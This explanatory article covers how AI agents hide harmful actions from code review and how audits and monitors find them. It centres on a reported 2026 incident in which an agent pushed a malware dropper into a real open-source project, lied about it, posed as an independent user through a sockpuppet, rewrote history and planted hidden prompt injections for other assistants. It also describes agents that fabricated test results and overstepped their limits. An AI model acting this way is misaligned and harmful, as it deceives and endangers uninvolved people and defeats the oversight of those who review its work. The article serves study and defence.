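# How AI agents have hidden malicious actions from code reviewers, and how reviews and audits can detect it

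## What does a code reviewer see, and what can be hidden from them?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change is added. Reviewers look for bugs, code that others won't be able to follow, and changes that do something other than what the author described. Many companies review code in some form, as do many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve.

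Code changes used to come from people, but now they often come from AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, running commands and using tools. Review is therefore one of the main points at which a person can catch an agent doing something it should not, provided the agent has not hidden it. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes an agent that tried in July 2026 to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

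### One small change, from edit to merge

In an invented example, a volunteer is the maintainer of a small program that scales recipes, meaning they have the power to accept changes into the project. The program prints "1 cups of flour", and a user asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads some files, finds the line that adds the "s", changes it, writes a test that expects "1 cup", and runs the tests. All of this happens on the user's computer, so the maintainer sees none of it.

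The agent saves its work as a commit, a snapshot of the files with a message, a date and an author's name. Together, commits form the Git history, a record of who changed what, kept by the tool Git. Much of this record is self-reported. Whoever makes a commit sets the author's name on it, as explained in *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* by GitHub, a site that hosts code for many projects. An author can back up the name with a digital signature, and GitHub then marks the commit "Verified". The mark ties the commit to a key, but it doesn't show whether the code is good or whether it was written by the key's owner or by an agent with access to the key. Most commits lack the mark. Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, found it on about 10% of commits in 60 popular projects, with security projects at 28%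 and machine learning projects under 3%.

The recorded sequence of events can also be changed. *Rewriting History*, a chapter of Git's manual, covers how to revise commits "so they look like they happened in a different way". The reasons are mostly ordinary, such as fixing a message, combining several messy commits or removing a password committed by accident. *Two regimes of Git* (2026) describes doing this often before sharing work, so that colleagues get a readable history without the mistakes. The recipe maintainer sees one tidy commit and cannot tell whether the agent got there on the first attempt or the ninth. Developers accept this practice, but the custom is to leave history alone once other people have it.

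Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for someone to approve it. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer gets a description with the discussion under it, the commits, the results of automatic checks, and the diff, which is the line-by-line difference between the old and new versions of the program. Here the diff shows one changed line and a few new ones in a test file. Git computes the diff from the files themselves, so the maintainer does not have to rely on the agent's description of what changed. But the diff covers only the project's files, so it would not show a command the agent ran, a message it sent or a document it deleted elsewhere on the user's computer. Reviewers also miss problems in lines they have read.

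The agent writes the pull request's description and could misstate what the code does, but the description is usually accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), a large comparison of agents' and humans' pull requests, found agents' descriptions consistently close in meaning to their diffs. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests and flagged 406 of them, or 1.7%, as clear mismatches. That figure is a rough estimate, because the scoring was crude (one check was whether a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files) and caught only 55% of the real mismatches in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand.

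Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45%, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes it had made. Many of the false claims were probably not lies. Over half of the 406 flagged pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and stock phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that these were drafts described before the work was done. Omissions ought to worry a reviewer more, because checking a claimed change against the diff takes seconds, while finding an unmentioned one requires reading the whole diff.

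Then the automatic tests run, and a green tick appears when they pass. The agent wrote one of those tests, so passing that test shows only that the agent's code does what the agent expected. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, anyone with write access to a project can also set a check's result, unless the project accepts that result only from a specific app. A stranger's agent doesn't have write access, but an agent working inside a company may well have it.

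The maintainer now comments, perhaps asking about "0.5 cups", and the agent sends a second version. How closely anyone reads the code at this stage depends a good deal on who they think the author is. According to an account published by Google engineers, most changes at the company have exactly one reviewer, whose checks include whether the code does what its author claims. Reviewers defer to authors on matters of approach. The company built the process around "the trust we place in our engineers to do the right thing", which is reasonable among colleagues who know each other and can lose their jobs. A volunteer reviewing a stranger's code knows much less about the author and may rely on what other people say about the change. GitHub can require approvals from people with write access, so a passer-by's "looks good, please merge" does not count towards the total. But the maintainer still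 reads the comment, which may come from a sockpuppet, a false account used to pose as an independent person.

Many AI-written pull requests get no review, according to research by Duma and colleagues cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). They also found that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen, and that the humans involved are often steering the agent more than independently checking its code.

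The last step is the merge, when the change becomes part of the program. The maintainer trusts that the merged code is what they approved. GitHub can cancel an approval if the diff changes afterwards, but only if the project turns that setting on. By default, GitHub blocks rewriting shared history on protected branches (lines of development the project has set rules for), but exempts the project's administrators from those rules.

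### Reading the change and reading the run

The recipe maintainer judged a few lines, but the agent may have taken two hundred steps to produce them. Auditing the run means reading those steps, usually in the transcript, the log of the agent's messages, commands and results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full log should contain: the instructions the model received, any outside text it read, its reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the software that connects the model to its tools, all with timestamps. An auditor could use such a log to tell whether the agent ran the tests before writing that they passed, and whether it went through the user's other folders during the run.

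An outside maintainer will rarely have the log, because the user or the company that runs the agent holds it and it may contain private material. It may also be deleted after a set period. Ezell and colleagues reported that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for policy violations.

Many transcripts also include a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The commands in a log show what the agent did, and the chain of thought may show what it was trying to achieve. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. An investigator with only the finished code would have had to guess the motive.

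Few people have time to read all this, so organisations hand the first pass to a monitor, a system (usually another model) that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents involving them. People then check what the monitor flags. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading after its July incident. NIST, the US standards agency, had people validate each case of successful cheating it reported from agents' test runs, but warned that its review tool might have missed some. Checking flags by hand removes false alarms but doesn't catch misconduct in runs the tool didn't flag.

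### What counts as concealment

Concealment is an action taken to keep whoever checks the work from learning about another action. An agent that tidies a file and forgets to mention it is not concealing the change, because it didn't omit it on purpose.

Suppose the recipe maintainer merges the fix and then notices that the program now shows ounces instead of grams, which nobody asked for. A test for grams fails, but the agent wrote "all tests pass" in the description. Several quite different explanations fit these facts.

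The agent may have made an honest mistake. It may have thought the units setting was part of the bug, run only some of the tests, and misread the output as covering all of them.

Some agents claimed that tests had passed when they had never run them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, distinguishes fabrication from error by whether the agent had any information it could have misinterpreted. In one session, a planning tool that was supposed to put questions to the user broke, and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent continued as if the user had chosen particular options, and saved a file of decisions that the user had never made. The study treats this as fabrication because an empty reply gives no basis for any specific answer.

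In the third story, the user had told the agent to leave the settings alone. The agent changed them anyway, then described the change as part of the spelling fix so that nobody would notice. This is concealment in the full sense, because the agent hid its own unauthorised act. An agent can also act without authorisation and disclose it. In an experiment Anthropic published, several models made unauthorised changes and disclosed them, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a training pipeline, let the run appear successful, and disclosed what it had done only under direct questioning.

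Finally, the agent may have been following someone else's instructions. While looking up cup sizes, it read a web page on which an outsider had planted an instruction to switch programs to ounces, and it obeyed. Planting text where an AI system will read it and take it as an instruction is called prompt injection. In the EchoLeak case, which Ezell and colleagues analyse, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. If a hijacked agent hides what it did, the intention to hide may be the attacker's, and a reviewer can look for the cause in the text the agent read just before its behaviour changed.

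Published counts do not always follow these distinctions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts behavior as "overselling" if a reasonable user would come away misled, whatever the agent intended. It counts behavior as "monitor evasion" if an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, even if the agent openly tells the user. Neither figure can therefore be read as a count of concealment.

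### Signs that the hiding was deliberate

An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its intent, but it is not conclusive. If the recipe agent wrote "the user said not to touch this, so I'll call it a spelling fix", that would strongly suggest it mislabeled the change deliberately. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its actions. An agent may also believe that it is in an exercise that involves no real people, and AISI could not be certain when its own agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

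A chain of thought that shows no sign of deception is even weaker evidence that the work is honest. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that cut corners on their tasks, found that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. The session with the sixteen empty answers fits that finding. The agent claimed in its private reasoning too that the user had made choices, so an auditor looking for a plan to deceive would have found only the same false statements. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that models penalised in training for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide the cheating.

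Steps that have no use except to hide something are a second kind of evidence, and they don't depend on the agent's own account. An investigator can test a step by asking whether it would make sense if nobody were checking. Joining three commits into one before sharing them passes, because developers do it every day. It mostly would not make sense to change a commit message after the maintainer has asked about it, so that it no longer mentions the units setting. However, innocent housekeeping and a cover-up can leave the same traces. An agent that deletes a log may have been told to clean up after itself, and an investigator who doesn't know the instructions and the timing can easily mistake a habit for a cover-up.

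If the maintainer asks whether the agent changed the units and it falsely says no, the denial may be an honest mistake. A model answers from the text in its context, and in a long run the early steps may have dropped out of that context, or a new session with no record of the work may be answering. A confession can also be unreliable. User feedback can reward agreeable answers over correct ones, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so a model may accept an accusation because the user made it. A false denial is stronger evidence of deception when the transcript shows that the agent still had the record of the change in its context when it answered.

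## How did an AI agent try to get malware past a volunteer maintainer?

In the last week of July 2026, an AI agent that AISI was testing submitted a bug fix to myNetwork, a small open-source program that scans networks. The fix worked, but the pull request also contained malware. A student spotted it and warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account under another invented name to back itself up. The maintainer rejected the change. The student thought he was arguing with a human hacker and only learned afterwards that it was an AI agent.

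### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability. An agent on a range works alone towards a given goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, using a virtual machine with hacking tools. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs.

AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. The agents could therefore reach GitHub from the start. AISI also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure what the models could do without these filters, which normally stop a model from helping with dangerous hacking. It found no attempt by the agents to break out of the sandbox, which isolated them from its other systems.

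AISI later catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 runs. Agents using Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to invited cybersecurity users, took 17 of them, in nine of the model's 43 runs (about a fifth). The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions in 44 combined runs.

These figures are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves. As The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub credentials in a public place, and agents in other runs found them, took over the account and used a shared repository (a project's stored files and their history) as a message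 board. According to AISI, most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort against myNetwork.

Some other actions looked more like ordinary hacking than deception. Sol put a malicious server on the public internet for a machine on the range to contact, but the attack failed for technical reasons. In another run, an agent's code ran on GitHub's machines without anyone merging it. But like the myNetwork agent, a Mythos 5 agent lied to people. After GitHub suspended one of the accounts, the agent filed an appeal in which it posed as a human.

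### A real project, chosen by mistake

The myNetwork run lasted 34.5 hours. As Sarah Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the software security company Socket, the agent searched the public internet for terms associated with the range's fictional setting. It found a real repository whose name matched one of them. It also found a developer whose email address used a domain the agent had already seen in its machine's record of recent internet lookups. Both matches were coincidences, and neither the project nor the people were connected to AISI.

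From these matches the agent concluded that a computer inside the range ran the developer's software and updated it automatically, so it planned to take control of that computer through a malicious release. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its victims through software they trust and install. The Hacker News wrote that the agent's reasoning was "wrong at every link" but that its tradecraft was not.

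A successful attack would not have helped the agent solve its task, because the range did not depend on the project. It would have harmed strangers by exposing anyone developing the program, and anyone who later downloaded its installer, to the malware.

The agent then researched two maintainers. It collected their email addresses, confirmed that one address was live, and read the project's public commit history to estimate when its target would be online. It also created several GitHub accounts under false identities and used one of them, miraholt31, to open the pull request.

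### A working fix with malware inside

The title, as AISI reproduced it, was "Fix crash by adding fallback". A maintainer who tested the new version would have found the crash fixed. But the change also included a dropper, a small program that fetches and installs other malicious software. The agent had designed the code not to run during the project's automatic tests, so passing them would not have ruled out malware. In a comment, the agent wrote that it had reviewed its own work and thought it was ready to merge.

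The description was true but incomplete. This omission is harder to catch than a false claim, which is what Gong and colleagues found most often in agent pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code. The change promised to myNetwork was in the diff, so a reviewer could find what the description left out only by reading the rest of the diff and asking what each line was for.

The agent also emailed both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers. Two carried malware, and the rest urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the emails were partly meant to steal GitHub credentials, which the agent could have used to merge the pull request itself.

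The agent also tried to recruit other AI systems. On myPhotos, another project by the same developer, it opened an issue, GitHub's term for a page where users report bugs and ask for features. The issue described an app that crashed on startup. It also contained a prompt injection, invisible to a person viewing the page, that addressed coding assistants by name and instructed them to run a malicious script. In a message styled as an automatic notice, the agent also claimed that the pull request was already approved and only needed to be merged. According to AISI, the message was meant for the next AI agent to come along.

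A false approval notice is a simple trick that a maintainer would recognize, but an assistant working on the maintainer's behalf might not know what the maintainer had approved. Gooding concludes more broadly that one agent can now produce many of the signals maintainers use to judge an unfamiliar contributor, including the contributor's history, other users' opinions and routine-looking bug reports.

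### The warning, and what the agent did next

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for GitHub projects to contribute to. More than 20 companies had turned him down for summer internships, and he hoped a record of useful work would help. He told Reuters that he came across the myNetwork pull request and realised it was a trap (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2026). "The PR contains a hidden malware dropper," he wrote on the project's page.

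The agent replied through miraholt31 that nothing in the pull request downloaded or executed anything. That was false, and the agent had written the code. Its later conduct rules out an honest mistake: it replaced the malware with a different version, which it could hardly have done while believing there was no malware.

The agent then used a sockpuppet, a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. "Brandt" said she had reviewed the code and found no malware. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning that AISI published, it planned to wait a few minutes after its own rebuttal before posting this comment, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Then miraholt31 thanked Brandt for the independent verification.

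The pause between the comments helped neither the bug fix nor the malware. It served only to mislead the people reading the thread, and the agent wrote down that this was its purpose. Investigators seldom get such direct evidence of concealment. It is unclear from the agent's reasoning whether it believed those readers were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later examined that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

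When the denial failed, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and rewrote the Git history of its branch, the line of development that held its proposed change. Developers often tidy a branch's history before sharing it, but the agent did this after it had shared the work and someone had publicly accused it of hiding malware there.

The agent also changed its story, now claiming that the suspicious code was left over from private testing and had got into the pull request by accident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes the agent publicly claiming to have fixed the mistake while quietly replacing the old malicious version with a new one. There were three versions in all, and according to The Hacker News, the agent replaced each one after someone flagged it on the thread.

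The agent's most dangerous lie was probably its claim that the code was left over from testing. Developers do leave test code in their work by accident, and maintainers hope that a contributor who does so will admit it and send a clean version. A maintainer who accepted the apology might well have read the second version less carefully than the first. However, the claim contradicted miraholt31's initial insistence that there was nothing to find. Anyone who read the thread in its original order could have noticed this, although the agent's edits to its old posts would have made that harder.

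The agent kept pressing for a merge and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request "for security reasons" and confirmed that it had contained a malicious dropper.

### What stopped the pull request

AISI's report first credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code. It later mentions a member of the public who had suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Reuters identified this person as Demir, and his account changes the story considerably. The maintainer decided to refuse the code, but the public warning came from Demir, whom nobody had asked to review it.

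Demir nearly backed down. He told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". Two apparent strangers had each explained in technical detail why he was wrong, and a false accusation on a public page is embarrassing for everyone. The second account had no formal say in the merge, but its support made Demir less confident.

Demir dealt with the doubt by running suspicious code in an isolated container and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him evaluate it. Neither check relied on anything that miraholt31 or Lena Brandt had written. Published reports differ on when he ran the code. Gooding connects the container test with the malicious instructions in the related issue and places it before the warning, whereas SC Media reports that he ran the code after the two accounts had answered him. The test carried some risk because the agent was briefly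 able to run commands inside the container, but it did not get out or retrieve any credentials. On an ordinary computer with saved passwords, the same test could have exposed them.

Claude's part in this is limited evidence that AI review works. The chatbot supported Demir's reading even though it came from the same company as the model that had written the malware. But Demir already suspected a particular pull request and asked Claude about it. An AI reviewer would have faced a much harder test if it had to pick out that pull request unprompted from a queue of ordinary bug fixes.

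Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so there is no public account of whether they had noticed anything before Demir's warning or how close they came to merging the code. Without that warning, a maintainer might have missed the dropper if they relied on the crash being fixed, the tests passing and a friendly comment from another user instead of reading every line. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

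Demir told Reuters that he had taken the agent for a human because it was clearly lying, and he had not thought an AI could lie to real developers. His checks still worked because they didn't depend on who had submitted the malware. But using an agent lets an attacker put more effort into an attack. Keeping up several identities, writing to two developers and arguing with a student for hours is tedious for a person, and Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts.

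### How AISI found out

AISI discovered the attack through its general security monitoring, not through the argument on GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

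The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days. Their transcripts recorded it, but no one was reading them closely enough to notice. AISI had no monitor built for watching this evaluation in real time, and acknowledged that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The timing of the alert was partly luck. The system reacted to the agent's use of Tor and could not recognise a lie in a code review. The agents had permission to use the internet, so a GitHub comment posted over an ordinary connection would have looked like permitted traffic. If the agent had not used Tor, the deception might have continued until someone read the transcript, or until GitHub or one of the targets traced the accounts to AISI.

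Once staff knew what to look for, they learned a great deal from the transcripts. They reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. AISI suspended internal access to Mythos 5 and three other models, and contacted GitHub, the models' two developers, Demir and the maintainer. GitHub suspended the fake accounts and helped remove what the agents had left behind. Demir had seen only what was public. The plan to time Lena Brandt's comment was in the transcript, which no one reviewing the pull request could have read.

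### AISI's explanation

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete the task it had been set. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. The task was difficult, and the agent kept looking for ways to complete it, some of which involved lying to people.

AISI had also made the task harder by accident. It gave agents on the newer, more difficult range the prompt written for the older one. That prompt ruled out of scope the first machine they were supposed to break into. An agent that took this seriously would conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. According to Gooding, this error affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions.

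The error helps explain why the agent went looking outside the range, but it explains much less about what the agent did there. An agent that believes its task is impossible can stop and report that, and AISI would then have discovered its mistake. Although this agent had read that one simulated machine was off limits, it ended up attacking the developers of a real program.

AISI also had not told the agents which uses of the internet it prohibited, or that they should not manipulate people. It explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers and users would want. A human security tester would not normally need to be told not to send malware to uninvolved volunteers, and AISI had assumed the same of the models. It admitted that it had been too slow to revisit its decision on internet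 access as the models became more capable.

### Was it a surprise?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a well-known blog about AI, was most surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents started attacking real targets, given the lack of sandboxing and the fact that AISI had deliberately disabled the cyber classifiers.

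He has a strong case about the attack. AISI gave agents hacking tools, a hacking task and a connection to the whole internet, and removed the filters meant to prevent dangerous hacking. In the preceding fortnight, OpenAI (on 21 July) and Anthropic (on 30 July) had also disclosed that agents had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. AISI conceded that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour, and that it could not tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

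AISI responds that the setup does not account for everything, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the faulty prompt alone, but a weaker reply to Willison, since those runs had the same open internet access and disabled filters. Both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had the faulty prompt, so the runs with a solvable task show agents exceeding their limits in less serious ways, not that an agent with a solvable task would mount a campaign against a maintainer.

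The deception is harder to attribute to the setup. Open internet access let the agent post on GitHub, but it doesn't explain why the agent invented Lena Brandt. A classifier that looks for hacking might have blocked the dropper, but there is little reason to expect it to block a polite comment from a satisfied user. The deception also distinguishes this case from the earlier two, which were mainly about agents reaching infrastructure. AISI wrote in its technical report that it had not previously seen unprompted deception of this severity against a real person in the real world.

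The test conditions were slightly less artificial than they sound. AISI stressed that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. But according to iTnews, the Mythos 5 that Anthropic supplies to invited customers also lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the related model on general release. Those customers are supposed to be doing defensive security work and may supervise their agents more closely than AISI did, but a maintainer who receives a pull request from one of those agents cannot tell how closely anyone is supervising it.

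## Did the agent know it was deceiving real people?

The agent that attacked myNetwork called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise, but they were real people. AISI's August report did not determine how far the agent had understood that. AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately, and both published their findings on 23 October 2026.

AISI found that the agent often said its targets were simulated and gave bad reasons for thinking so. In replays of the run, it also kept attacking after learning facts that led it to say, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Better information should prevent a repeat if the agent was only misinformed, but it will help much less if the agent tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

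### How the two investigations worked

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which is based largely on the records, goes through the myNetwork transcript in detail, then covers the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises what Anthropic found in those eight. In six, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer that ran the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for that reviewer.

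AISI replayed the myNetwork run under altered conditions, which compaction makes possible. During a run of many hours, the model's record periodically gets too long, and the model replaces it with a summary and continues from that. The summary then holds most of what the agent knows about its own past, so a researcher can edit it to change what the agent believes it has learned.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious pull request. In some runs, they then let the agent carry on for up to 50 turns while another model invented realistic replies to its commands, so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed. Comparing the two shows whether the agent's actions match its answers.

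The original summary called real people "personas" and part of their setting a "sim", so the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that a maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that only a coincidence of names linked it to the cyber range, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Across ten models, the agent continued the attack in 42% of runs, meaning that it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

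The two investigations were not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they went, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. Each also had a stake in the result, since AISI had set up the faulty test and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review.

### More facts did not stop the attack

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it said, more than half the time when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The clarifications did not change its behaviour, and with all 16 in place it continued the attack in every run.

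The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK. In it, they told the agent that the maintainers were real outsiders and that it should leave them alone and undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A direct order failed in three runs, which is too many, but it worked in the other 22. Giving the agent 16 facts had worked in none, even though one of those facts was that the maintainers were out of scope. The agent seems to have responded much more to being told what to do than to learning whom it would hurt.

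The test was somewhat hard on the agent, because the edited summary contradicted itself. It described the maintainers as real and out of scope but still listed the pull request as a possible next step. People also usually put rules about scope in the instructions at the start of a task, and an agent might give those more weight than a line in its own notes. Neither point explains why the agent never stopped under the 16 clarifications.

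Mythos 5 was the worst case, but Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also frequently attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

The size of this gap between words and actions depends on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The other three models may have answered the question about harm correctly because it raised a possibility they had not been considering.

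In another experiment, the researchers asked models to investigate the maintainer and report back. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly concluded that the maintainer was real. This result is harder to use because the investigation took place in a simulation, so Mythos 5 was, in a sense, correct.

### One argument, step by step

Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of argument that the maintainer was simulated, all of which they considered clearly invalid, and published examples. In one answer, Mythos 5 argued roughly that an exercise needs a designed way in, and that the only possible way in the agent had found was through the maintainer and resembled attacks that a modern exercise might include. It continued, "Responsible exercise authors stage such personas rather than pointing operators at strangers," and concluded that the maintainer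 must be staged.

The first step is reasonable, since people who build these exercises normally make them solvable. The second had a cause the agent didn't know about. AISI's faulty prompt had prohibited the intended way in.

The quoted sentence is also true, but it should have led the agent to the opposite conclusion. If responsible authors don't send agents after strangers, and this maintainer looks like a stranger, then attacking the maintainer is probably not the intended solution. The agent could conclude that the maintainer wasn't a stranger only by assuming that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in dispute.

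This argument appeared in 17% of Mythos 5's answers. In the most common argument, found in 90% of answers, Mythos 5 took a project file with instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or bait for an attack, but plenty of human developers use that assistant. In 49% of answers, it cited the maintainer's invitation to contribute as grounds for suspicion, though open-source maintainers often invite contributions. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as proof of an artificial world, although the year was 2026. It occasionally took the fact that separate websites agreed on the date as a sign of a thorough forgery.

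The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they treat this as a sign of bias. It is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real and a model that concluded otherwise had only poor arguments available.

Two other findings are harder to explain away. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. For the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack progressed, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it solve the task, and it gave more invalid arguments.

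What the agent had learned in the meantime does not justify the change. The researchers had Opus 5 judge whether the replies to the agent's commands supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the replies counted against a link in 18 of the 25 runs, made no difference in six, and supported a link in only one.

### Confusion, motivated reasoning and dishonesty

AISI's replays don't fit well with the most charitable reading, which is that the agent was sincerely confused. Such confusion is plausible, because exercises like this do contain invented people and companies, and a mistaken label in one summary can be carried into the next as an established fact. But better information should clear up the confusion and so change the agent's behaviour. In the replays, the agent behaved no better even when its answers improved, and removing the misleading labels didn't stop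 the attack.

Confusion is a better defence in some other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Those models had a false statement from the people in charge to rely on, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

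Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that the agent's reasoning depended partly on which conclusion would allow it to continue. As this explanation predicts, the errors favoured continuing, they multiplied as the agent committed itself further, and contrary facts had little effect. They think the "motive" is probably completing the task, and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help with a task, whether or not the evidence supports them. They call their evidence for this cause relatively indirect because they lack detailed information about how the models were trained.

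Often, though, the agent did no explicit reasoning about harm, biased or otherwise. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which the attack continued contained explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. An agent absorbed in a hard technical problem may never consider whether anyone will get hurt, yet still answer correctly when a researcher asks. The researchers similarly suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the agent's answer shows what it could have worked out, which may differ from what it was considering when it wrote to the maintainer.

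Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That can be true even if the agent thought the readers of Lena Brandt's comments were simulated characters, or an AI agent working on the maintainer's behalf. In either case, it was still trying to make them believe something false, so the comments were concealment.

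The agent may instead have known that the people were real and written its excuses to mislead anyone who read its reasoning. If so, we would expect an excuse in nearly every attack, but many attacks contained none. The excuses that do appear are also careless. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 considers tampering with a public discussion, notices that a real user is active there and reminds itself to be careful. It then decides that the thread is "presumably staged", while adding that the other user is real. This reads more like an attempt to dismiss a doubt than a prepared cover story.

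The experiments cannot rule out a cover story, however, because they rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which the researchers could not independently verify. Transcripts can also make the agent look better than it was. The original one contained an apparent refusal to continue the task, but AISI thinks this came from a separate model that was summarising the agent's reasoning. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, and an auditor could easily mistake one for a moral objection by the agent.

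On this evidence, simple confusion is a poor explanation of what Mythos 5 did. The agent had access to enough information to doubt that its targets were staged, and it could state the right conclusion when given the facts plainly. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether it argued its doubts away or mostly never had any. In either case, it would not have had to write down a plan that a monitor could flag.

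### GPT-6 Astra's pull requests in simulated projects

AISI had already found similar deception in a model from another company. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAI model in 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a difficult hacking exercise, a list of permitted targets, a summary of failed attempts and an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. The summaries suggested next steps, but none was a supply-chain attack. Other AI models played the systems and people the agent dealt with. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

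Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%. GPT-5.5 did so in none, but the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached the time limit while the agent was still trying to create an account, so the rates might have been higher with longer runs.

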